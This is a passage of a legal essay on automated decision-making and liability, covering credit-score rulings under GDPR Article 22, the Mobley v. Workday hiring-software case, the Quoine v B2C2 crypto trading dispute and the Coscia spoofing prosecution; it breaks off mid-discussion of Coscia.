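The CJEU read "decision" so broadly mainly because a narrower reading would leave a "lacuna in legal protection" for people like OQ. She can demand to know the logic behind an automated decision only from whoever made it. If SCHUFA's score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation. The bank might owe her one if its refusal was itself solely automated, but it generally knows only the score and could not tell her how SCHUFA had arrived at it. The court also saw a risk that companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

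A bank that uses a computer to score its applicants and automatically reject those with the lowest scores would be making solely automated decisions. If it instead bought the scores from an agency and had a clerk confirm each rejection, the applicants would be no better off, but the agency could say it had made no decisions, and the bank could say its clerk had made them.

The gap is a good reason for wanting the agency to explain its scores, but a weaker one for saying that the agency decides. The judges could instead have closed the gap by holding that a bank may not rely on a score unless it can get an explanation from the agency and pass it on. A bank is better placed than an applicant to insist on an explanation. But the GDPR does not spell out such a duty, and the duty would have left SCHUFA free to ignore OQ's own request.

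Even when a bank treats the score as one factor among ten, the applicant cannot get the agency's reasoning from the bank, so the gap in information is just as wide. If that gap were enough to make a score a decision, every score would be one. The judges did not go that far, and tied their answer to the lender's reliance on the score.

### Two lenders and the same thousand scores

Genicot's main objection to the ruling is that, because of that choice, the same score can be a decision when one lender uses it but not when another does.

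An agency sends the same 1,000 scores to two lenders. Both set the same cut-off, which 800 applicants pass and 200 fail. Employees at each lender review every application and may override the result, by lending to someone who failed or refusing someone who passed. They override it in 2 cases at the first lender and 150 at the second.

The Wiesbaden court's finding was about what happens to people with low scores, which a lender's overall rate of following the score does not show. The first lender follows the score 99.8 per cent of the time and the second 85 per cent, so the totals make the first look like the bank in *SCHUFA* and the second like a lender that uses scores as a guide. The table gives one possible breakdown for the first lender and the two extremes for the second.

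| Lender | What the employees did | Low scorers refused | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lent to 2 people who failed | 198 | 99% |
| Second, if lenient | Lent to 150 people who failed | 50 | 25% |
| Second, if strict | Refused 150 people who passed | 200 | 100% |

If the second lender's employees were strict, the lender refused every applicant with a low score, and none of the 150 departures from the agency's results helped these applicants. In that case, the second lender draws on low scores more consistently than the first, although its employees departed from the agency's results 75 times as often.

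Agreeing with a score is different from relying on it, so even the right percentage would not show whether a lender relied on the score. The first lender's employees may have studied each applicant's payslips and debts before looking at the score, and reached the same answer in 998 cases because the agency's scores are accurate. The second lender may have a standing instruction to approve all existing customers whatever their score, in which case its employees exercised no judgement of their own.

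The important question is whether a different score would have changed the outcome. A regulator could test this by giving employees a sample of old files with altered scores and counting how many of their answers changed. It could also ask how long employees spend on each file, what they can see apart from the score, and whether they have to justify departing from the score but not following it. Employees who have to write a memorandum each time they disagree with the score will probably disagree less often.

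The agency has none of this information. It sold the same product to both lenders, and its legal duties depend on what their employees do afterwards. Genicot, crediting Binns and Veale, adds that the GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions before processing their data, when the agency cannot yet know whether its score will count as one. Landlords, employers and insurers may also buy the score, and each may use it differently. A similar difficulty arises with scores for job applicants, which are at issue in the American litigation over Workday's hiring software.

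The objection is weaker than it first appears, because the law often classifies an act by its results. Whether a blow is an assault or a killing depends on whether the victim dies, which the attacker does not fully control. The agency is also involved in what lenders do with its scores, since it sells them for that use. It could ask its clients how they use scores and make honest answers a condition of sale. The timing problem is real, but an agency that cannot tell which scores will be decisive could give everyone the information.

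Genicot suggests that the law might treat every credit agency score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose people's scores for a reasonable fee and describe the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how the scores are later used. The American example seems to support a more modest change, because Congress required an explanation without calling the score a decision. In Europe, calling a score a decision also brings a prohibition, which would be excessive when a lender ignores the score. Europe could require an explanation of every score and apply the prohibition only to scores that lenders follow.

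### What an explanation has to contain

*SCHUFA* established that a credit agency may owe someone an explanation, and in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) the CJEU considered how good that explanation has to be. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court and lost, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, saying the agency had already told her enough. She went back to court, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU what "meaningful information" meant.

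The CJEU held that the agency must explain, concisely and in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, and neither would a detailed account of every step in the calculation, because neither would help her understand or challenge the result. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

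This suggestion is useful because a person can act on such an explanation without understanding the model. If an agency tells her that two more years at the same address would have raised her score by six points, she can check whether it has her address history right. But if the agency and the lender are different companies, the agency can only say what would have changed the score. Only the lender, which sets the cut-off, knows whether six points would have been enough. *SCHUFA* gave OQ a right against the company that knew how the score worked, but she would need information from both companies to learn what would have got her the loan.

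*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also dealt with trade secrets, which SCHUFA had given as its reason for telling OQ so little. An agency that wants to withhold something as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the agency's interest against the applicant's and decides whether the applicant may see it. National law may not rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

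### When a person signs off

The credit cases provide little guidance on human reviewers, because the CJEU held that the decision was made before any reviewer became involved. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered human reviewers in three rulings on April 4, 2023, eight months before *SCHUFA*. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had brought those cases with support from a drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange.

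In one of the cases, Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud, which ended their work through the app. Its software had detected suspicious activity, but Uber said employees on a specialist team in Kraków had made the decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal did not, because Uber had not shown that the employees' part was much more than symbolic. For example, Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge they had.

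The court in Uber's case required the company to prove human involvement. This is sensible because a driver who receives a message about fraud cannot know whether an employee studied his trips for an hour or just clicked a button. The majority in *Pintarich* had resolved a similar imbalance of information in the tax office's favour. On the court's approach, the first lender's figures would not be enough to condemn it, since a reviewer who agrees with the computer 998 times in 1,000 might be conscientious, but the lender would have to produce evidence about her work.

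In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles it compiled on drivers and used to allocate work. Like SCHUFA's scores, these scores are predictions that affect someone only through a later step. But Ola both produced the scores and used them, so it could not say that another company had made the decision, and the drivers knew whom to ask. Uber's disputes over automated decisions have continued, and *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on the company to such decisions under Article 22.

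The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR and defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement are meaningful.

The statutory definition roughly matches what the European guidelines and the Amsterdam judges had already said, but meeting it has different consequences. In the EU, a solely automated decision with significant effects is unlawful unless an exception applies. The British Act generally allows such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, including information, a chance to object and human intervention on request. It keeps a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health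 records. A British lender therefore has less reason than a German one to claim falsely that a person reviews its decisions, since admitting that nobody does usually brings extra duties rather than a ban.

The Act does not specify whether a credit agency's score can be a decision. Its wording focuses on whoever takes the decision, which in ordinary language is the lender. The reference to profiling would make it harder for a lender to rely on a clerk who always follows the score, but it would not obviously help an applicant who wants an explanation from the agency. British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU decided it after the UK left the EU.

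### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed its own changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU data laws meant to reduce costs for business. Article 22 now begins with a person's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, then lists three exceptions. The Commission's version would instead begin by allowing solely automated decisions only in those three situations.

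This change from prohibition to permission may be smaller than it looks. The CJEU already reads the existing text as a prohibition with exceptions, and a rule that allows something only in three situations forbids it in all others. But the text would no longer state explicitly that the person has a right, and a court can use that statement to interpret the exceptions narrowly when their wording is unclear.

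The Commission's other change, to the exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract, has more practical importance. At present, one can argue that automation is not necessary if an employee could make the same decision. The Commission would rule that argument out. A lender would have to show that it needed to make a decision about the applicant's credit, which almost any lender could do, but not that it needed a computer to make it. The applicant could still demand that a person intervene afterwards, but no person would have to be involved unless she asked.

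This would clearly help a bank that automates its own refusals. It is less certain to help SCHUFA, because SCHUFA has no contract with the people it scores. But the exception refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", so SCHUFA could argue that the bank's contract is enough. The Commission did not propose a definition of "decision", so the ruling that a score can be one would still stand.

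The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, accepted only part of this. In February 2026 they began discussing a compromise text. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, welcomed the text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because it appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council's draft negotiating position of June 22, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is consistent with that reading, since its recital on Article 22 again describes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But the draft keeps the Commission's point about contracts, that a controller may automate a decision even if "the decision could also be taken by a human".

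If that approach becomes law, people will formally keep the right, but companies will find it easier to use the main exception to it, which covers contracts. This exception matters most where people are most likely to face automated decisions, such as in applications for a loan, an insurance policy or a phone contract.

The June text was a draft. The governments revised the package several times before their ambassadors agreed the Council's position on October 21, 2026, so the June recital indicates the Council's approach but may not match its final wording. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany's reported objections concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

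None of this is law yet. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) explains that negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has adopted its own position. Rudl says this should happen in February. Two parliamentary committees published a joint draft in June. It largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier committee draft had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members of the Parliament have since submitted more than 1,000 amendments to the package.

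## Hiring software in the Workday case: tool or participant in the decision?

Employers often get their scores from another company too, but American federal law has no equivalent of Article 22. A rejected applicant who blames the software has to rely on discrimination laws that Congress wrote with human employers in mind. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in February 2023 against a company that sells recruitment software. Employers put Workday's application pages on their own websites, and some also switch on features that assess applicants.

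No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The main rulings so far are about whether applicants can sue Workday. To decide that, the judge had to say when software stops being an employer's tool and becomes a participant in the hiring decision.

### A rejection at 1:50 in the morning

*Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024) is a ruling on Workday's request to dismiss the case, so Judge Rita Lin, who also heard the case about Google's call-centre software, had to take Mobley's account as true. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's screening tools, and that all of them turned him down.

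One of those jobs was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing much the same work as a contractor. He applied for another, at Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Lin thought it plausible that a computer had made that decision. But the timing is weak evidence of whose rule the computer was applying, since a requirement set by the employer would also reject people overnight.

### Who counts as an employer

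Mobley sued under three federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability. These laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday was not the employer for any of the jobs he was denied. His first complaint called it an employment agency. According to Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, the court dismissed that complaint but let him try again. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, then filed a brief supporting him. Lin still held that Workday was not an employment agency, because agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself.

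His other argument succeeded. All three laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Federal appeals courts elsewhere had held that an outside company is an agent in this sense if an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as hiring or firing. Choosing which applicants get an interview is plainly such a function. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated this function to Workday, so Lin allowed him to sue Workday as their agent.

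Workday objected that the words "any agent" make employers liable for what their agents do, but not the agents themselves. It cited *Miller v. Maxwell's* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit had refused to hold individual supervisors liable. Lin replied that Workday had raised this argument too late and that the argument was wrong anyway. The judges in *Miller* had wanted to spare people with limited resources, and had thought that an employer facing liability would control its own supervisors. Workday is not an individual employee, and nobody had alleged that its customers tightly controlled its tools.

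An agent normally works under the control of the person it acts for, but in Workday's case the lack of close control was a reason for holding the agent liable. Workday has a strong incentive to insist that its customers are in charge, and it told the trade publication HR Dive that they "maintain full control of their hiring processes".

In this theory, the agent is Workday, not its software. The word "agent" can mislead now that people call some software an "AI agent", and Lin wrote of delegating work to "an automated agent versus a live human one". But the defendant is Workday, and she did not have to decide whether a program can believe or choose anything. In a later ruling she described "an actor (Workday, through its algorithmic decision-making tools)", much as she had treated Google as acting through its call-centre software.

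### A vendor who knows and an employer who doesn't

Before the hearing in May 2024, Lin sent both sides a hypothetical case. A software vendor deliberately sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The vendor knows this, but the employers do not. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be accused of intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that if the law did not cover the vendor either, it seemed that nobody would be liable.

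Here someone at the vendor intends the discrimination, whereas no person had the required state of mind in the Law Commission's example of the system that misled investors. Treating the vendor as an agent makes the law apply to it, but would not make anyone liable for intentional discrimination if a model had learned to reject Morehouse graduates without anyone noticing.

A claim of disparate impact can cover that case, because it does not require proof of intent. The applicants have to identify a specific hiring practice and show that it caused a significant disadvantage for a protected group. Suppose a program recommends 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 300 of 1,000 Black applicants. The Black applicants' rate is 60 per cent of the white applicants' rate. Under a common rule of thumb, the four-fifths test, a figure below 80 per cent is evidence of disparate impact. An employer may still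 be able to justify the practice by showing that it is related to the job.

Workday also told HR Dive that its technology uses only qualifications, not race, age or disability. That would be a good answer to a charge of intentional discrimination but a weaker one to a charge of disparate impact, because a program that is never given applicants' ages may still score them lower for a long career or an old degree.

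Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but Ninth Circuit precedent requires proof that an employer intended to disadvantage the group, not just that it knew this would happen. He can ask to restore these claims if he finds evidence of intent. The mental-state test therefore still applies to intentional discrimination. For disparate impact, Lin used the role test to decide whether the law covers Workday, but deciding whether Workday broke the law requires something close to the effects test.

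The judge was generous to Mobley in assessing his evidence of disparate impact. She compared his record to that of 100 similar, qualified applicants rejected by one employer. But one person might be rejected 100 times because he sent the same badly written CV each time, an explanation that is unlikely to cover 100 different people. The comparison may be enough to start a lawsuit, before the applicant has seen any of the company's data, but it could not prove that the software treats groups differently.

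### The spreadsheet and the pension tables

Lin accepted that most software vendors are not agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has not helped decide whom to hire, and neither has the company whose email program delivers the rejections. On Mobley's account, Workday was different because its software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

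Workday wanted Judge Lin to distinguish software from people. She answered that this "artificial distinction" would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". Her example was *Spirt*, a 1982 case about a company that managed an employer's pension benefits using mortality tables that gave men higher payments. The court held the company liable as the employer's agent, without asking how it calculated the payments. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program designed to pay women less.

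The two examples seem to conflict. If it doesn't matter whether a person or a program does the job, then a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by birthdate is doing part of the employer's job, just as an outside clerk would be. Workday's use of artificial intelligence can't be the difference, although Lin mentioned it several times, because a program that looked up pensions in a table would be just as mechanical as the spreadsheet.

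The best explanation is that what matters is who chose the criterion. The employer chose to filter by birthdate, whereas the pension company would have built the lower payments for women into its program. The role test alone does not capture this difference, because it is based on what job the machine does and not on whose judgement went into it.

### Three ways to reject a nurse

Suppose a hospital recruiting nurses with Workday's software sets one filter to reject anyone without a nursing licence and another to reject anyone born before 1985. Lin dealt with filters like these in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). She said that someone screened only on criteria "specifically selected by the employer alone" has no claim against Workday as an agent, even if Workday's software did the screening. A nurse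 rejected by the birthdate filter would still have a claim against the hospital.

Now suppose the hospital switches on Candidate Skills Match, one of the features in dispute. The program extracts skills from the job advertisement and each CV, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Workday argued that this is not a recommendation, because the program cannot reject anyone without some action by the employer. Lin answered that software can participate in a decision without making the final one, and that a "low" score could amount to refusing to recommend someone. The hospital wrote the advertisement but did not decide how the program would match a CV to it.

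The hospital might also tell the software to reject everyone with a low score. The hospital would then choose the cut-off, while Workday would produce the score. Since the hospital would not have chosen the criterion alone, the software still seems to participate in the decision. Lin also thought the applicants could sue together however much weight each employer gave the scores, whereas in *SCHUFA* whether the score counted as a decision depended on the lender's reliance on it.

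The hardest case is a model trained on the hospital's own past choices. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's (2025) summary of the complaint, the applicants say Workday's tools may reproduce and worsen employers' past discrimination. One feature, the Workday Assessment Connector, allegedly detects that an employer disfavours members of some group and then recommends them less often. Workday's lawyers told Judge Lin that this feature only connects employers to other companies' AI, but offered no evidence.

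If the hospital's managers have hired few nurses over fifty, a model trained on their choices might learn to give low scores to people with long careers. The vendor could say that it had added nothing and was carrying out the hospital's preferences, as a spreadsheet would. But nobody at the hospital chose that rule or could find it written down. The managers may each have had different reasons for the people they turned down, and the vendor designed the model to treat all their choices as the right answers for future hiring.

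The vendor's design seems a good enough reason to treat the vendor as a participant, although the hospital supplied the pattern and should share the blame. An employer that writes its own filter at least knows what the filter does and can try to justify it. Lin has not decided the point, and said that Workday could argue later that its recommendations are "mere rote implementation of employer preferences".

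### Fifteen thousand applicants

In the same ruling, on May 16, 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for people aged forty and over to join Mobley's age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard for approval a "low bar". The approval mainly meant that other applicants would receive a notice inviting them to join.

The group covers people who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened. The result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire, and Workday must have either passed it to the employer or rejected the person automatically. Workday warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that alleged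 large-scale discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

She also held that members need not have been qualified for the jobs. Having to compete on unequal terms is enough of an injury to let them seek an order against Workday, even if they would not have been hired on equal terms. Members who seek money may have to show more.

The age claim could still fail on a point of law. Two federal appeals courts have held that only employees, not job applicants, can bring disparate-impact claims about age. Lin disagrees. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 a judge refused to let Workday take the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately.

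### Claims under California law

Three more named plaintiffs have joined Mobley, and the case now includes sex discrimination and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that the California law could not protect people who lived and applied for jobs in other states. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin rejected this argument on June 22, 2026. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, and Lin found that connection to the state sufficient.

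Workday also argued that it could be liable under the statute only if its customers were. Lin disagreed. She relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision and held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the hiring. An applicant can therefore sue Workday under California law without proving that a particular employer discriminated. Lin also allowed one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, to claim that the software treats signs such as medical leave as evidence of poor health.

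Private lawsuits matter more than they used to. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC had never brought its own case against an employer for using AI. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases lower priority, but that Connecticut now bars employers from defending themselves by saying that AI did it.

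### Whose data would prove it

In two filings on November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that a court would therefore have to judge separately for each job whether Workday acted as an agent.

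Workday also says there is "no evidence" that its AI ever assessed most of the people who joined. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained did not include it. This serious gap in their case is partly a result of who holds the data. In May 2025, Lin expected that Workday could probably retrieve applicants' records, and that graduation years could stand in for ages. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, reports that the court has since refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data. The court found that the records are in separate accounts, which Workday's contracts forbid it to open freely.

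The plaintiffs cannot see Workday's own bias tests either. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

The applicants' statements mention 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed AI features and nearly 500 that had not. Workday argues that the applicants report the same outcomes from both groups, either a rejection or silence. If older applicants did equally badly without the AI, it would be hard to blame the AI. But most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or silence, whatever their age. It would be more useful to compare how much worse older applicants did than younger ones with similar qualifications, at employers that used the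 features and at employers that did not.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She will decide whether the applicants can keep suing as a group, not whether the software discriminated. If Workday wins, each applicant might have to pay for an expert to study a model that assessed thousands of other people, in a dispute over one job.

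## Trading programs: whose knowledge and whose intent?

An applicant who claims disparate impact does not have to prove intent. But traders who want to escape a bad deal often have to prove what the other side knew, and prosecutors of some trading crimes have to prove what the trader meant to do. Both are hard to prove when programs make the deals in fractions of a second and nobody is watching. In a contract case in Singapore and a criminal case in Chicago, judges looked to the program's design for evidence of that knowledge or intent.

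### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Quoine, a Singapore company, ran an exchange where people traded cryptocurrencies with one another. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, constantly placing orders to buy and sell so that other traders had someone to deal with. A program called Quoter set Quoine's orders using prices from other exchanges. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update Quoter, which stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. One executive estimated that Quoine made about 98 per cent of the exchange's market-making trades, according to the Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Over the next six days, the list of open orders nearly emptied.

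B2C2, an English firm, also traded there. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its software, which normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. The software would stop working if there were no orders, so Boonen gave it a fallback price. For selling ether, he first chose "a very high number" of bitcoin, then reduced it to 50 and finally to 10 bitcoin per ether. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04.

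Two other customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange continually estimated what it would cost them to buy the ether back, based on the orders on its list. On the night of April 19, so few orders remained that the exchange calculated both borrowers might be unable to repay. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, and soon the best offers left were B2C2's.

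In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, at 10 bitcoin each or a tiny fraction less. At the market rate it would have received about 12 bitcoin in all. Pulsar owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange did not check whether its customers could pay.

Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them. B2C2 sued, pointing out that Quoine's own terms made a filled order "irreversible". Quoine relied on a risk notice on its website reserving the right to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that the notice had never become part of the contract. Quoine's main remaining argument was that the trades were invalid because B2C2 knew the buyers were making a mistake.

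### What the programmer had in mind

Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side only ought to have known, provided that it behaved unconscionably. These rules fit the case of a buyer who sees that a seller has typed the wrong price and hurries to accept. They fit B2C2's case less easily, because nobody at B2C2 knew that the trades were taking place.

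If that settled the matter, a firm that traded by computer could never lose a case of this kind. The court quoted two academics, Low and Mik, who said that this "cannot be correct". The judges avoided this result by looking for knowledge at an earlier time.

Four of the five judges, led by Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, first held that the trades were contracts even though nobody had known about them. The traders had chosen to be bound by whatever trades their programs made, much as the owner of a ticket machine agrees to sell to anyone who puts in a coin. In *Pintarich*, by contrast, the tax office's letter had no effect as a waiver because no official had reached the conclusion in it.

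The majority then considered what B2C2 knew. They stressed that its program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and that it could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. They therefore asked what Boonen had known from when he wrote the program until the trades. The time after he wrote the program matters because a programmer might learn of someone's mistake and leave the program running to profit from it.

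The judges described what Boonen had to know in two ways that are not quite equivalent. In one passage they asked whether he knew, or should have known, that traders would "only ever" accept his price by mistake, and whether he was trying to take advantage of them. In another they asked whether he had contemplated, or should have contemplated, that a mistake might arise, and had designed the program to exploit it. A programmer who expected nine in ten such trades to be mistakes, and set the price hoping for them, could fall outside the "only ever" wording because of the tenth trade. The second wording is better because the programmer's conduct is wrong if he set out to exploit mistakes, however likely he thought they were.

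Boonen was not at fault under either wording. The trial judge had believed his evidence that he chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something extraordinary happened. Boonen had thought trades at that price unlikely, and had not considered that the exchange might force borrowers to buy. The trial judge called the choice opportunistic but not sinister. The majority added that Boonen would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events".

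The majority also rejected the main version of Quoine's argument for the simpler reason that the buyers had made no mistake about the terms. The programs had traded at 10 bitcoin, and that was the figure in the contracts. The buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. The majority then examined Boonen's state of mind, assuming that this kind of mistake might be enough.

### What a trader would have realised

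At 6:15 on the morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email came too late to show what he knew at the time of the trades, and that its wording suggested he had not planned for them. Lord Mance, who dissented, considered it the most important document in the case.

Mance agreed that the buyers had made no mistake about a term, but thought the court's more flexible power to set contracts aside should cover a mistake this basic. He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew about the trades and the state of the market could have attributed them to anything but a serious error. Boonen's firm was connected to 15 exchanges, so he could see almost at once that the price of ether had done nothing unusual.

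Mance objected that the majority's approach leaves out the best evidence, the state of the market on the day of the deal. In an ordinary case about a mistaken price, a judge uses it to decide whether the price could have been genuine. Boonen had written in the fallback price by June 2016 and could not have known what the market would look like the following April. Under the majority's rule, B2C2 benefits from that ignorance. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them should not have to accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

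His approach resembles the role test, because he imagines a trader in the program's place and considers what that trader would have realised. The majority thought this artificial, since everyone on the exchange had agreed to trade without a person in that place and had not bargained for a right to review the trades afterwards.

The majority are convincing about Quoine, which caused the breakdown and could have written a proper right of cancellation into its terms. They are less convincing about B2C2, because Boonen's innocence in 2016 is a weak reason to let the firm keep money that he knew by morning came from an accident.

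Still, Mance's test would be harder to apply in other cases. A price 250 times the market rate is plainly an error, but a trader who had paid one and a half times the market rate might also claim that something must have gone wrong. Assets can also be resold quickly, and B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance noted this, but nobody had argued that it should prevent the court from undoing the trades.

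The majority therefore held that B2C2 was entitled to recover the proceeds of the trades from Quoine. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much that this would have caused substantial hardship, and had left damages for a later hearing.

### A program that learns

The majority limited their rule to deterministic programs. Cheong and Zou (2025) write in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* that this "sidestepped the more complex question" of programs that develop their own responses. The trial judge had mentioned that question, saying that the law on knowledge would have to develop, particularly for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

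The majority's reasoning depends on the programmer being able to foresee what the program might do, so determinism is the wrong test. A trained neural network can give the same answer to the same input every time, provided that nobody retrains it or adds randomness, even though its developers could not have predicted the answer. A program that chose at random between two prices Boonen had typed in would not be deterministic, but he would know both prices.

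Suppose B2C2 had instead used a program that learned from past trades which orders made the most money. The program detects that when an exchange's main market-maker stops placing orders, some borrower will soon have to buy ether at any price. It starts holding back B2C2's ether for those moments and offering it at 10 bitcoin per ether. Nobody at B2C2 chose the price or has noticed the pattern.

If the court asked only what the programmer foresaw, B2C2 would win easily, even though this program is much better adapted than Boonen's to profiting from breakdowns in other people's systems. Under the majority's rule, a firm would be better off if its program found this way to profit than if its programmer did.

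The rule can partly deal with this. It covers what "the person running the algorithm" learned before the trades, so it would count against B2C2 if an employee had spotted the pattern and left the program on. Singapore law also treats deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge. A court might find that a firm that never checked its program's prices ought to have known. But it would also have to find unconscionable conduct, which an earlier Singapore case had held depends on actual knowledge. A careless but honest firm would therefore probably keep the money, though the majority noticed the tension between the two requirements and left it unresolved.

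*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore's law of mistake, argues that the problem of knowledge is hardest when a system acts without a person checking it first. The article aims to prevent "unfair reliance on non-determinism". B2C2 would be relying on it in this way if it pleaded that its program was unpredictable after choosing to use an unpredictable one.

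Mance's test would apply unchanged to the learning program because it does not depend on how the program arrived at its price. For the same reason, it treats Boonen's safeguard and the learned trick alike. That is acceptable when the only question is whether to undo a trade, since B2C2 would get its ether back and would not be punished.

Cheong and Zou describe a compromise proposed by Vincent Ooi, another academic. The firm that uses a program would bear the risk of its failures, unless the other side unreasonably exploited an obvious mistake. This rule would probably have protected the buyers in *Quoine*, but traders would still bear the losses from smaller errors.

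### The decoy orders

If a crime requires intent, a court must find that the trader himself had it, and cannot convict him because of what a reasonable person would later have realised. Spoofing is such a crime, defined in an American statute of 2010 as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Cancelling orders is common, and the defendant in the main case argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of theirs. Whether an order is criminal therefore depends almost entirely on the trader's state of mind when he places it.

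The defendant, Michael Coscia, traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a commodity at a later date. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, describes one round of his copper trading. His program offered five contracts for sale slightly above the market price. It then placed large buy orders at steadily rising prices, which made demand appear to be growing, and somebody bought the five contracts.

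The program then did the reverse. It placed an order to buy five contracts at a slightly lower price, and offered 184 for sale to make the market appear to be falling. When somebody sold it the five contracts, it cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second and earned the smallest possible price difference on five contracts. Over about ten weeks in 2011, Coscia's programs repeated the process tens of thousands of times and made him $1.4 million.

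Coscia could not have thought about each order in the time available, so the prosecution relied on how he wanted the programs to work. Jeremiah Park, the programmer he hired, testified that Coscia asked for programs that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Park understood this to mean getting a reaction from other traders' algorithms. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or if anyone filled part of a large order or all of the small one.

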